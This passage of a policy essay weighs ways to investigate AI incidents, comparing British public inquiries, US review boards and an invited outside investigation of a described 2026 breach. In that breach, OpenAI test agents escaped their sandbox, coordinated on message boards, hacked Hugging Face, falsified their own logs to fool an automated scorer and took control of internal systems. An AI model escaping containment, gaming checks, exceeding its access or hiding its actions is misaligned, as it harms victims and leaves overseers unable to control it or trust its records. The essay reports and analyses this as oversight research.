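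The inquiry accounts for some of the delay, but nobody knows how much. The detective in charge said it may have slowed the criminal investigation without damaging it (Housing Today's *Grenfell inquiry ‘slowed down’ criminal investigation but did not damage it*). The police also had an enormous amount of their own work. They had taken 14,400 statements by May 2026, and their summaries for prosecutors exceeded 2.2 million words, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met investigation into Grenfell Tower fire on track to submit all charging*. If prosecutors bring no charges, many families will probably think less of the inquiry, even though its findings will be no less accurate.

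### What research says about openness and participation

Little evidence exists on whether public hearings persuade anyone. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 publications from law, political science and other fields. Researchers in these fields treat openness as central to an inquiry's legitimacy, and cite criticism of the Iraq Inquiry's secrecy. But the reviewers found only two studies that had sought the views of people inside an inquiry.

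One of the two studies, by Schlembach and Hart, concerned the inquiry into abuse at Brook House, an immigration detention centre. They interviewed the chair and witnesses from outside government. The participants judged the outcome largely by whether the procedure was fair, thorough and open to them, and cared less about having a senior judge in charge. This supports the case for participation, but it comes from one inquiry, and the witnesses were not the people under suspicion. It doesn't show whether a manufacturer would accept a damaging finding because the procedure was fair, and the manufacturers at Grenfell did not accept the damaging findings about them.

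Goodwin and colleagues also describe drawbacks. Witnesses may speak less candidly in public, and whistleblowers may suffer retaliation. Some scholars think that lawyers are good at reconstructing a single event but tend to look for individual fault and miss the pressures that made a mistake likely. In an AI case, they might establish clearly who misconfigured a sandbox but explain poorly why the company was rushing.

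A newer problem, according to Flinders, is that the public now expects inquiries to help victims heal as well as to allocate blame and draw lessons. Flinders warns of "mission creep", in which each new task raises expectations, costs and delay. Flinders also cites a survey in which two-thirds of the British public trusted inquiries to stay independent of ministers. Williams is wary of the polling series the survey belongs to, because the firm behind it has published too little about its sample and also sells services to inquiries.

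Williams attended a day of closing statements at the Grenfell inquiry in June 2022 and counted two members of the public among the lawyers. Both had left by mid-afternoon, and no reporters came. Williams contrasts this with the day Langstaff published the infected blood report, when hundreds of survivors and relatives gave him a standing ovation. Both inquiries worked under the same Act, so the chair's manner may matter as much as an inquiry's legal powers.

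The Hillsborough Independent Panel is a stronger challenge to the case for a judge-led inquiry. It investigated the 1989 football stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool supporters, and it had no power to compel anyone. It worked mainly from documents, consulted the families closely, and is widely credited with exposing what the authorities had hidden for two decades. This suggests that full disclosure and respectful treatment of the victims can achieve much of what people expect from hearings. An AI investigation might take the same approach if the developer kept complete logs and had to hand them over.

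### Core participants after an AI incident

The victims of Grenfell were known, and most of them had lived in one building. They could meet, organise, hire lawyers and embarrass a prime minister. The people an AI system harms may live in several different countries and may never learn that it harmed them. The British rules would fit some participants in an incident like the Hugging Face breach much better than others.

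| Possible core participant | Why they might qualify | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Direct role; likely criticism | Its lawyers might see the victim's security secrets |
| Its engineers | Direct role; likely criticism | They need lawyers who do not work for their employer |
| The company that the agents broke into | Direct role; significant interest | It may have security failures of its own to hide |
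| People whose data the agents reached | Significant interest | They may not know that it happened |
| Regulators | Possible criticism | They may be investigating the developer themselves |
| Campaigners and outside researchers | Perhaps a significant interest | Caring about AI is not the same as having a stake in this event |

A chair can designate people as core participants only if they consent, so they must first be identified. The rules help with large groups by having people with similar interests share one legal representative, as the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Guidance on applications for designation as a core participant* explains, but that lawyer still needs clients to take instructions from.

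An AI inquiry could appoint an advocate for victims nobody has identified yet, with the same access to evidence as any other participant. Britain already has an Independent Public Advocate, created in 2024 to support victims after major disasters, though the post was not designed for data leaks. In the inquiry into child sexual abuse, a panel of victims and survivors advised the chair but took no part in the findings. A similar panel would suit a group that is easier to consult than to represent. The COVID-19 inquiry invited anyone to submit their experiences and had collected more than 35,000 accounts by 2024. Open submissions work when people know they have been harmed, but few people could describe what an AI agent did with their password.

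Campaign groups would offer to speak for the missing victims, and the chair should hesitate to let them. If a group that wants to slow AI development represented everyone whose data had leaked, developers would treat the victims' questions as lobbying. The victims might disagree about regulation or have no opinion on it.

Williams proposes a permanent Council of Inquiries that could advise Parliament to order an inquiry when ministers refuse. Such a council would help if a government wanted to protect a favoured AI company. But Williams would reserve inquiries for cases where a public body has probably failed and other routes to justice are exhausted. A breach inside a private company might not involve a public body's failure, and exhausting the other routes could take years.

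### Whether seven years is tolerable

If an inquiry into the July 2026 breach took as long as Grenfell's, it would report in 2033. Even an average British inquiry would finish around the start of 2029. Grenfell's final report was still useful after seven years because buildings last for decades and many still had dangerous cladding. The models that broke into Hugging Face will probably be long out of use by 2033.

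Britain changed the law before Moore-Bick finished his inquiry. The government commissioned a separate review of building regulations from Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, who reported in less than a year. Ministers banned combustible cladding on new high-rise flats in 2018, and Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022. An AI inquiry could likewise leave urgent technical fixes to a quick expert review and concentrate on questions that will stay relevant for longer, such as whether managers ignored warnings. Sweden and Norway hold faster and cheaper inquiries than Britain, but they hold them in private. An AI inquiry that did the same would lose the openness that is supposed to make people believe the findings.

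Moore-Bick's two phases were a sensible attempt to publish something early, but he chose an unfortunate order. He started with the night of the fire, so he criticised the firefighters five years before the panel gave its verdict on the manufacturers. An AI inquiry that copied him would blame the security staff who missed an alert long before the inquiry reported on the executives who approved the test. A first report limited to the chronology and urgent dangers, much like the NTSB's factual reports, would avoid this. It would need no warning letters, so the panel could publish it within months.

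## The case for outside researchers invited by the developer: OpenAI and Hugging Face

Three outside researchers published a factual report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August 2026, five weeks after OpenAI admitted its part. They worked without a statute, commissioners or a judge, and got the evidence because OpenAI gave them access. In an invited investigation like this one, outsiders examine an organisation on terms it has agreed to. Supporters of this approach think rival factions will believe capable outsiders who have studied the raw records and do not work for the company. The obvious objection is that the company chooses the outsiders and can refuse any of their requests.

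In July OpenAI ran a routine test of how well two of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without unrestricted internet access. But the agents found a way to exchange messages and got online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence linking the intrusion to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

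### The terms

Almost at once, OpenAI came under pressure to explain the Hugging Face hack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*. METR wanted a more systematic response, and The Decoder covered its proposal in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July.

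Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

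The outside researchers had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. Although it let the company share the blame with ExploitGym's developers, the question was also sensible.

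The agreement left out three subjects that METR had proposed to investigate: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training and might be corrected.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free computing credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The credits were hardly a gift, since the investigators used them to run AI agents that read OpenAI's records. But accepting them made the investigators depend on OpenAI for computing power as well as evidence.

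OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It withheld some background on how the research model was trained and limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, the running text in which a model works through a problem. The private version they gave OpenAI had more than 100, and they could paraphrase the others in the public report. They opened the public report with a declaration that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. The investigators could have refused to sign the declaration, so OpenAI had a reason to negotiate over each cut.

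### Three visits instead of one

The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent had done and thought. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

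On 3 August the investigators asked for a much broader set of records, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling the data would take substantial extra time. During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how much they were missing by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript they had. They therefore warned in their next draft that they might have missed important events.

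OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back. On 15 and 16 August it gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators checked again and concluded that the agents in the enlarged set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity during the attack.

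The last visit changed the report a great deal. During it, the investigators discovered that agents had successfully falsified some entries in their own logs, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after two days, their report would have been thinner and missed one of the most worrying facts.

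OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it also had an incentive, because the alternative was a public report stating that most of the evidence was missing. Investigators without subpoena power can still put some pressure on a company if they measure what it has not given them and are free to publish the result.

### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

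The investigators also corrected a widespread belief about the agents' motive. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They feared it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check OpenAI had not included. The Decoder had reported, in its account of Hugging Face's forensic analysis, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but they had worked out how to produce the answers before they attacked anyone.

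On the question OpenAI added, the report cites ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task had nothing to try except cheating, and while looking for ways to cheat, it tended to find the other agents.

Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they always wrote about the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The investigators could not rule out more serious deception, because some records were incomplete and they had relied on AI to read most of the rest.

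### The argument for taking the invitation

An invited investigation can be very fast. The investigators started work eight days after OpenAI's announcement and published four weeks after that. California's attorney general served his subpoena more than a month later, and an NTSB investigation normally takes at least a year. Even an incomplete report is very useful if it comes out before the models are obsolete.

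It also gave the investigators access that nobody else had managed to get. As KQED noted, no law in force when their report appeared required AI developers to disclose such incidents publicly. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August asking for all materials on its internal review. Six days later, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for the agents' logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had still not released them. By then the three researchers had analysed about 1,300 transcripts and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

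The outside researchers also knew what to ask for. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to check the clock. They then matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Few prosecutors' offices could have done this in August, and OpenAI's engineers may have talked more freely to fellow researchers than they would have to a prosecutor.

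Supporters can also argue that gentle terms encourage the next company to let outside researchers in. If OpenAI had been punished for its candour, a rival's lawyers would advise keeping outsiders away. The attorneys general may already have given them a reason to do so, since a demand for everything connected with an internal review could include private drafts that invited researchers leave behind.

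A company can decline to invite anyone, however gentle the terms, which weakens this argument. A system that depends on invitations will therefore reveal the least about the companies with the most to hide. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed containment failures, but others may have had them too.

### OpenAI's investigation of itself

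OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It disclosed more about the company's mistakes than the three researchers did, because the researchers had agreed not to examine those mistakes.

The trouble had started in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May some of them had used the server to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the server, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message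 board by 8 July.

OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It said the significance of the messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This is a serious admission, and companies rarely invent facts that make them look careless. But OpenAI did not say who knew about the messages in May, or who decided to resume testing in July.

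Outsiders checked very little of this. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it retained them to assist its lawyers. Companies often do this so that they can claim legal privilege over the experts' work. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

| Period in 2026 | Main events | Who investigated |
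|---|---|---|
| May to 25 June | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet | OpenAI and its hired advisers |
| 26 June to 6 July | Agents take control of the package server, which fails | OpenAI and its advisers; METR and Redwood, briefly |
| 7 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI, METR and Redwood, and Hugging Face |
| 14 to 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI and its advisers |
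| 19 July onwards | OpenAI discovers the activity and responds | OpenAI and its advisers |

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-established part of the story because three organisations, including the victim, examined it. Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's on when the intrusion ended, and the two companies found they had been looking at the same stolen credentials. Only OpenAI has given an account of the following week, when agents got deep into its own systems.

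In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents and had included no code, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, similarly complained that OpenAI's report contained "essentially no verbatim model reasoning" and nothing on how employees had reasoned. METR and Redwood had supplied verbatim model reasoning, but nobody has supplied an account of the employees' reasoning, which would do more to settle who was responsible.

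Anthropic also had containment failures. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered them with OpenAI's, under a heading about both companies' models escaping tests and hacking other firms. When developers investigate themselves, each decides how far back to look and what counts as an incident, so readers cannot tell whether a company that reports more failures has worse controls or searched harder.

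### Few people disputed the facts

Groups that disagree about AI mostly treated the investigators' findings as settled. Casar and several safety researchers repeated the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents while attacking the process that produced them. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who want a federal investigator, relied on the finding about the scorer in their *Guardian* article, as Common Dreams reported. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, whose columnist discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic, admits and corrects the columnist's earlier mistake about the motive.

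Most of these readers gave up nothing by accepting the report, since it suited both people who want regulation and people who fear loss of control. OpenAI's conduct is more informative because the report embarrassed the company. When Casar demanded answers, OpenAI referred him to the METR and Redwood findings. But it had been given a chance to edit those findings beforehand, and citing a published report was easier than handing over the logs.

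Ethan Perez, who leads the alignment team at the competing lab Anthropic, wrote after the breach that "no lab has a robust solution" and that Anthropic should act as if the incident had happened there. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack a wake-up call. Platformer, which quoted both, noted that Clark had already signed a letter calling for preparations to slow AI development, so the findings supported his existing position.

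People who think the danger is exaggerated did not need to dispute the numbers. Neil Chilson's argument that people designed the sandbox and set the objectives is consistent with OpenAI's admissions about missed alarms, and the impossible tasks also support it. One LessWrong commenter, who is not sceptical about AI risk, thought ExploitGym was itself a significant cause and should be retired. According to Platformer, some investors dismissed talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to capture their regulators, but they were objecting to a proposed remedy rather than the findings.

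Some readers stretched the facts a little. Casar wrote that agents had tried to alter their logs "to avoid detection", and Common Dreams described them as hiding from OpenAI's human workers, but Wijk and colleagues had found that the agents were overwhelmingly concerned with the automated scorer. Casar also stated that OpenAI let its tests continue after both the June and July alarms, whereas OpenAI says it took the server offline after the July alarm and resumed two days later. These errors are small, but they all make OpenAI look somewhat worse. An investigator could reduce such errors by publishing a one-page list of findings that corrects the most likely misreadings.

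### The dispute over scope

Critics were much angrier about what the investigators had not examined. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist, said the later compromise of OpenAI itself "seems like an even more concerning incident" than the one the investigators studied. In a passage that Platformer quotes, he argued that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up a lasting hidden presence inside the company or copied their own weights out of it, though he doubted that either had happened. OpenAI says it rebuilt the compromised systems and shut down the models, but no outsider has confirmed this, so people have to decide how far to trust the company.

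OpenAI told the investigators that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face but poor for a study of how OpenAI lost control of its agents, which is what most of the factions wanted to know about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) noted the same gap, since OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs as early as May.

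Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that other outside researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. According to Blumenthal (2026), they thought the company had known about the site by June. He asked whether OpenAI had given METR and Redwood any data on it. Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged that agents also communicated elsewhere and warned that they were not assessing any wider pattern. Their report was still accurate within its stated scope, but the discovery made that scope look less adequate.

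Blumenthal, citing *The New York Times*, also wrote that OpenAI had allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was 18 days, but almost all the transcripts came from one week. Both descriptions are defensible, and the confusion shows why an investigator should publish the dates of the evidence as well as the dates of the mandate.

### The dispute over independence

Casar dismissed the arrangement as "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. The harshest criticism came from people who share many of the investigators' worries about AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter wrote that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people again. The commenter praised the researchers' work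 and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another reader regretted the limits but thought the report was much better than having only the company's version. Jackson and Ford, writing in *Transformer*, did not blame OpenAI alone. They concluded that nobody responsible for frontier AI was prepared, including the safety researchers.

The investigators had partly conceded the point in a footnote. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from admitting outsiders in future. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

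This admission is unusually honest, but it is hard to interpret because readers can't tell which sentences would have been sharper. OpenAI commented on structure, emphasis and tone as well as on secrets, and the investigators revised the text in response. They describe these comments as feedback, so the LessWrong commenter's charge of broad editorial control goes too far. But a company can influence the wording without a veto if the investigators are already thinking about whether it will invite them back.

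Some evidence suggests that the researchers remained free to criticise. Cotra later wrote, in a personal essay quoted by Platformer, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra also told Axios that the industry needed rules that are "enforced uniformly and fairly", which suggests that Cotra does not think invitations are enough. By 9 September, Blumenthal had cited a post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, to support a warning that design changes in OpenAI's newest model might make such investigations harder. None of this went into the report, where OpenAI had a say. Leaving such opinions out probably helped people with other views accept the report's facts, although a sceptic who reads Cotra's essay may wonder whether those facts were selected neutrally.

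Blumenthal concluded that audits should be mandatory, as his own bill would require. A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders had already asked the Trump administration for a federal investigation with help from independent auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Invited researchers would still be useful under either proposal. A federal investigator would have to find people able to read the transcripts, and these three have already read them.

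Until such a law exists, developers could easily make their invitations more credible. They could sign the terms before anything goes wrong, when nobody knows which dates or questions will prove embarrassing. They could also let the victim name one of the investigators. Hugging Face, for example, had its own records of the attack, understood AI well and had strong reason to ask what OpenAI had known in May.

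## Whether the choice of investigators changes who believes the report

Letting Hugging Face name an investigator is useful only if people care who the investigators are. Supporters of a technical board, a bipartisan commission and a judge-led inquiry disagree about who should serve, but they all assume that the right members will make people believe the report. Sceptics think readers look at the findings first and judge the panel by them. If the sceptics are right, a faction will find a reason to reject an unwelcome report whoever signs it, and most of the arguing over seats is wasted effort.

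Political scientists have tested this a few times, mostly on ordinary citizens.

### One scandal, two kinds of author

*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) reports two web experiments on 474 British citizens. Everyone read a newspaper-style story about Nerpo, an invented drug that turned out to be harmful after the Department of Health approved it. The story was based on Opren, a real arthritis drug that its makers withdrew in 1982 after 83 people died. The story also mentioned that the minister had supported the approval, to give readers some reason to blame him.

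The first experiment tested whether a minister escapes blame by appointing an inquiry. Half the participants read only the story. The others also read that the minister had asked a senior judge to investigate all aspects of the affair. Participants then rated how responsible the minister, the department and the drug safety agency were, whether their heads should resign, and whether the department and agency needed reform. Reading about the inquiry made no significant difference to how much they blamed the minister (p = 0.95).

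The second experiment tested whether people believe a judge more than a politician. After the story, participants read a short verdict that either cleared the department or criticised it. Some read that it came from the judge's inquiry. The rest read the same words as part of a speech in Parliament, by the minister if the verdict was favourable and by the leader of the opposition if it was critical. Participants rated how biased the verdict was on a ten-point scale, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan reversed the scores to measure credibility.

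| Average credibility out of ten | Judge's inquiry | Politician's speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Clears the department** | 4.13 | 3.85 (minister) |
| **Criticises the department** | 6.22 | 3.77 (opposition leader) |

People found a judge who cleared the government hardly more credible than the minister defending himself. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility" because their trust in the inquiry depended on what it concluded.

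But the choice of author can matter. When the verdict was critical, the judge scored about two and a half points higher than the opposition leader for identical words. Participants also rated the inquiry's verdicts as more accurate than the politicians' (6.68 against 5.78), whichever way the verdict went.

People who read the critical verdict held the officials more responsible than people who read the favourable one (7.69 against 6.97), but the judge's report did not shift readers' opinions significantly more than the politicians' speeches did. Readers could think the judge less biased without giving the judge's conclusions more weight. A respected panel investigating an AI incident might likewise win praise for its fairness but change few minds.

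The study used only one story, and most participants thought criticism of the department was more accurate than praise. We therefore can't tell whether people trust reports because they criticise the government or because they match what people already think. In AI, a critical report may not match its readers' views, because harsh criticism of a developer would please some factions and anger others. Participants also saw only a small difference in tone between the two verdicts, so stronger wording might have had larger effects.

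The sample is also smaller than it looks. Sulitzeanu-Kenan dropped people who failed simple questions about the story, which left 399 participants, and then weighted their answers to resemble the electorate. The weighted sample came to 522, more people than had taken part, which makes the results look more precise than they were. The significant effects also appeared without the weighting, so the inflated sample probably did not create them.

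A real inquiry followed the same pattern. Lord Hutton, a senior judge, investigated the death in 2003 of David Kelly, a government weapons scientist. Lawyers and politicians praised how he ran the hearings, and some saw the hearings as a model for later inquiries. His report in January 2004 largely cleared the government. A YouGov poll that month found that 55% of people thought the report a whitewash and 26% thought it balanced. The chairman of a parliamentary committee suggested to Hutton that he had been "sainted" during the hearings and became "an establishment lackey" when he reported, and Hutton agreed. The judge was the same throughout, so the public must have lost trust in him because of either his findings or his reasoning. In the same poll, 54% wanted another judicial inquiry, this time into the Iraq war.

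### Why a reader might reasonably distrust an acquittal

Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests that people form their opinions early and want an inquiry to confirm them. But sensible reasoning about who appointed the judge could also explain the results. In every version with an inquiry, the minister under suspicion had appointed the judge, and might have picked one who would clear the department whatever the evidence showed.

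Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability i that the officials behaved properly, and a probability c that the investigator will clear them regardless. Assume also that an honest investigator always gets the answer right. If the report clears the officials, the reader should now believe they behaved properly with probability

i / (c + (1 − c) × i)

Suppose a reader is 30% confident that the government is blameless, and thinks the judge is as likely to be tame as honest. A report clearing the government should raise that confidence only to 46%. If a better way of choosing the judge cut the chance of a tame one to 10%, the same report should raise it to 81%. A critical report would convince this reader completely in either case, because a tame judge would never write one. This roughly matches the experiment, where the judge gained a lot of credibility from criticising the government and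 little from clearing it.

On this account, the choice of investigators could matter a great deal, but less for people who have nearly made up their minds. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the finding is true should move to about 10% with the suspect judge and 34% with the better one. Either way, they would still reject the finding, but less confidently.

The experiment can't separate this explanation from wishful reading, because it never varied who appointed the judge.

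### The Winograd report

Israel's government appointed the Winograd Committee in September 2006 to examine how its leaders had run that summer's war in Lebanon. Critics said a government should not choose its own investigators, and wanted a state commission of inquiry with members chosen by the president of the Supreme Court. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and the legal scholar Yifat Holzman-Gazit surveyed 1,001 people when the committee was formed, and surveyed 500 of them again in May 2007, after the committee had published a severe interim report.

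The objections to the appointment seem to have done little to reduce trust in the report. Paz reported in *Study* (*The Jerusalem Post*) that about 80% of respondents trusted the interim report and 55% trusted it completely. The researchers attributed this trust mainly to the report's criticism of the government, which matched what the public already thought.

*Form and Content* (2016), their academic article on the panel, found that only some of the inquiry's institutional features predicted whether people considered its findings legitimate, while the report's content was strongly and consistently associated with legitimacy. This is still somewhat encouraging for designers, since the institutional features were not all irrelevant.

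Surveying people about a real inquiry, before and after it reported, is more realistic than showing them an invented one. But the committee did not clear the government, so the survey cannot show what Israelis would have thought if it had. The averages also hide differences between groups. Paz reported that Jews trusted the findings more than Arabs did, and that residents of the centre trusted them more than residents of the north, where most of the rockets had landed. Similarly, most of the public could trust a report on an AI incident while the people harmed by the incident do not.

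### Citizens are not factions

Someone who reads about Nerpo on a website has nothing to lose and decides alone whether to believe it. A developer reading a report on its own breach may face lawsuits because of the report, so its lawyers will study the whole text, hire experts to attack the weakest section and tell journalists what they found. Campaign groups on the other side will do the same.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan deliberately kept such reactions out of the experiment because newspapers and politicians influence what the public thinks of a report. That was sensible for measuring the effect of a judge on individual readers. But most people will hear about an AI report from somebody with a stake in it, so the experiment leaves out much of what would decide how the report is received. Organisations can also accept a finding privately and dispute it publicly, which a survey of citizens would not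 detect.

The closest evidence on organised groups comes from food regulation. In *Independent agencies, credible policies?*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2025) studied how stakeholders judge the European Food Safety Authority, which gives the European Union scientific advice on food. They found some evidence that stakeholders who saw the agency as more independent also thought its science more credible, but their experiments did not consistently show that independence caused the credibility. Stakeholders' existing positions on the issue strongly influenced their judgments.

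One reason for the difference may be that people call an agency independent because they like its conclusions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc still consider independence necessary but don't think it can offset the effect of prior beliefs. This is a serious warning for anyone designing an AI panel, because food companies and campaigners resemble the AI factions far more than a sample of British voters does.

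The investigators' behaviour may be easier to change than their reputations. *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* describes a survey experiment in Slovakia and Finland that varied how independent, competent and warm the same food agency appeared. When politicians contested its advice, signs of competence and warmth made citizens see the agency as more legitimate. The researchers had also expected signs of independence to help, but they report benefits only for competence and warmth. An AI panel could apply this by explaining its methods well and treating the people affected with respect. However, the participants in this study were also citizens, and a developer's lawyers may be harder to persuade.

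### A board that disappeared during an investigation

All these studies assume that the investigators get to finish their work, but the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board did not. President Joe Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after Russian spies used software from the company SolarWinds to get into federal agencies. His administration modelled it on the NTSB, but the board lacked that agency's subpoena power, permanent investigators and basis in statute.

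The board began work in early 2022 with 15 members. About half were federal officials, and the rest included executives from Google, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks, who kept their company jobs. This gave the government expertise it could not have hired, but it also meant the board had to ask companies for evidence that their competitors might then read. Biden ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds breach. It instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never produced a SolarWinds report. Because its chair was a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, the board was not well placed to resist when the government changed what it was to investigate.

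The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known investigation concerned a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to impersonate users and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft also corrected its public explanation of how the key was stolen after the board questioned the company about it repeatedly.

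The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft for government customers. She stood aside from the review. Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced her as acting deputy chair, had co-founded and since left CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software. Google later cited the report when promoting its own office software as a safer choice.

Microsoft therefore had an easy argument for dismissing the findings. Yet in June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. This is strong evidence of acceptance because Smith was conceding fault in front of Microsoft's largest customers, though they also gave him a commercial reason to sound sorry. The case suggests that a company can accept a damaging report from a panel with obvious conflicts of interest if the facts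 are hard to dispute and its customers believe them.

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to end the misuse of resources. The dismissals stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. Because the order covered every committee, it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to suppress this particular investigation.

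An AI board could lose its members just as easily, perhaps while investigating a company with allies in the White House. It would then produce no report, so careful selection of its members would make no difference.

### Who could appoint and remove an AI board

Lawmakers from both parties have since proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. A statute would stop a president from abolishing the board with a memo, but it would not necessarily protect the members. The NTSB has a statute too, and the administration still dismissed its vice chair. Much would depend on who appoints the members, how long they serve and what counts as grounds for removal.

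Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, answered these questions in detail in a separate bill in July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The heads of the institute, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would also appoint people from outside government, including specialists in testing models and technical experts, some who work with AI developers and some who don't.

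This would be a board of experts, with seats for industry and no rule on party balance. Consumer groups, civil rights groups and people who think the dangers are exaggerated would have no category of their own. The secretary could appoint some of them as people with other useful knowledge, but would not have to.

The bill protects the mix of members better than it protects individual members. Members would serve for up to three years and could serve one more term. They would elect the chair, who could serve for no more than two years. If a member left early, the chair would nominate a replacement from the same category where practicable and the remaining members would vote on the choice, so a new commerce secretary could not simply give an academic's vacant seat to a lobbyist.

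But the secretary would strongly influence who takes up a seat. Within 60 days of each appointment, the secretary must decide whether to restrict the new member's access to classified information, and anyone restricted loses the seat. The bill sets no test for this decision. It also requires the board to remove members who break its conflict-of-interest policy, but does not rule out removal on other grounds. American law usually lets the official who appointed someone dismiss them unless a statute forbids it, so the events of January 2025 could happen again.

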